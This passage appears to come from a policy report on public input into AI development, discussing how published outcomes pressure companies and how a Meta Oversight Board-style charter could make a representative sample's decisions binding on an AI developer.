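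The samples did constrain the companies, though more weakly, by making refusals visible. Because OpenAI published what participants wanted and which requests it turned down, outsiders can judge its reasons and check later whether it did what it said it would. This pressure depends on the developer's willingness to publish, and it works best when the result is specific, since a vague one such as "people want good governance" is hard to refuse but also hard to enforce.

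CIP recommends that companies asking for public input have a third party run the process under a written agreement or similar independent safeguards. It cites the charter of Meta's Oversight Board, a panel of appointed experts who review decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta has promised to carry out the board's rulings on individual posts unless this would break the law, but it can decline the board's advice on general policy. An AI developer could make a similar promise to a representative sample before asking it anything. For instance, it could agree to follow the sample's decision on default behaviour that users can change, and to publish a reason within a fixed time whenever it rejects a decision about a hard rule.
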